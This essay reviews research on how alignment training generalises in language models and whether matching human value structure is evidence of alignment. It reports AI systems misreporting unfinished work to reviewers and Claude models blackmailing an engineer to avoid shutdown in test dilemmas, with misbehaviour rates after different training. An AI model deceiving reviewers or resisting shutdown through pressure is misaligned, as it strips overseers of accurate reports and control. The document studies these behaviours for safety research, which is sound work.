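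How accurate the model's judgements must be depends on how the system uses them. If the model is comparing three care homes for an elderly father, the accuracy of ordinary human judgement will usually do. If the system searches billions of possible plans for the one the model scores highest, even rare errors matter, because the search favours plans that the model overrates. People's judgements would fail under such a search too.

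Researchers also disagree about how well current models behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thinks that most are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more critical. It reports that AI systems play down problems in their work and sometimes convince reviewers that they have finished a task when they have not, occasionally even when the reviewers were told to look for that exact kind of cheating. These systems could surely explain why it is wrong to mislead a colleague, so a lack of understanding probably isn't the cause.

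### How far value training spreads

If models organised their behaviour by human value concepts, training them on a few cases should change how they behave in many others. Training does sometimes have such broad effects, and they can be harmful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made it misbehave much more widely. Insecure code shares little vocabulary with other kinds of bad conduct, so the models must connect them at a more abstract level.

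Misconduct could spread through the value circle or through a simple distinction between good and bad behaviour, but the two predict different changes. If training made a model more power-seeking, the circle implies that achievement should rise and universalism should fall, while values a quarter-turn from power should barely change. With only a good–bad distinction, every value that people regard as worthy should fall. Steering GPT-4o towards power had effects like those the circle predicts, but steering is temporary, and training may have different effects.

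*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on deliberately training models in good values. It describes training meant to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model can blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests after different kinds of training.

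| Additional training | Amount of text (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about ethics | about 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the tests, because in them a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks it through. Training on them still worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas resembling the tests, and it did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

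The reasons in the training text seem to have mattered more than the actions. To produce the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly lower than with no extra training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the constitution doesn't discuss such situations.

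These results favour the view that training can draw on concepts a model already has. But a model may know about values without caring about them. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. However, models that remembered the constitution better also committed blackmail less often.

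OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. OpenAI trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs. The model then behaved worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and independent work, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived later training. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

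Anthropic's view became more cautious during 2026. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Human value concepts may still guide some of what a model learns, but developers can't assume that training a model to be honest in conversation will also make it honest when it works alone on someone's computer.

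None of these experiments measured structural fidelity, so they don't show whether training spreads further in models whose values are arranged more like people's. To test this, researchers could take several base models that match the circle to different degrees, train each on examples of one value, and measure how its behaviour changes for the other 18.

### A starting guess, a diagnostic and evidence of alignment

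How closely the structure has to match human values depends on what developers use it for. If a system uses it as a starting guess about a person, the structure only has to improve the system's predictions. A rough circle might do that, and the system can correct its guess by asking the person questions. The structure helps if the system needs fewer questions, or does less harm before asking them, than a system without it.

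Developers could use structural fidelity as a *diagnostic* to decide where to look for problems. If the match with the circle weakened after instruction tuning, as it did in Qwen3.5-9B, they could check whether the model had also become worse at predicting what different people want. Individual errors suggest more specific tests. For example, embeddings place stimulation too close to hedonism, so developers could check whether a travel assistant recommends white-water rafting to people who asked for comfort.

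Measures of hidden states may become more useful as models put less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But a value circle describes what a model represents in general, so it doesn't reveal what the model is planning in a particular case.

A match is weakest as *evidence of alignment*, because a system needs an accurate picture of people's values both to help them and to manipulate them. Suppose we think it equally likely that a capable model is aligned or misaligned, and that 95 per cent of aligned models and 90 per cent of misaligned ones would match the human circle. Finding a match then raises the probability that the model is aligned from 50 per cent to only

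0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51 per cent.

Finding no match would lower it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or 33 per cent. With these invented figures, a poor match would justify investigating the model, but a good match should barely increase our trust in it.
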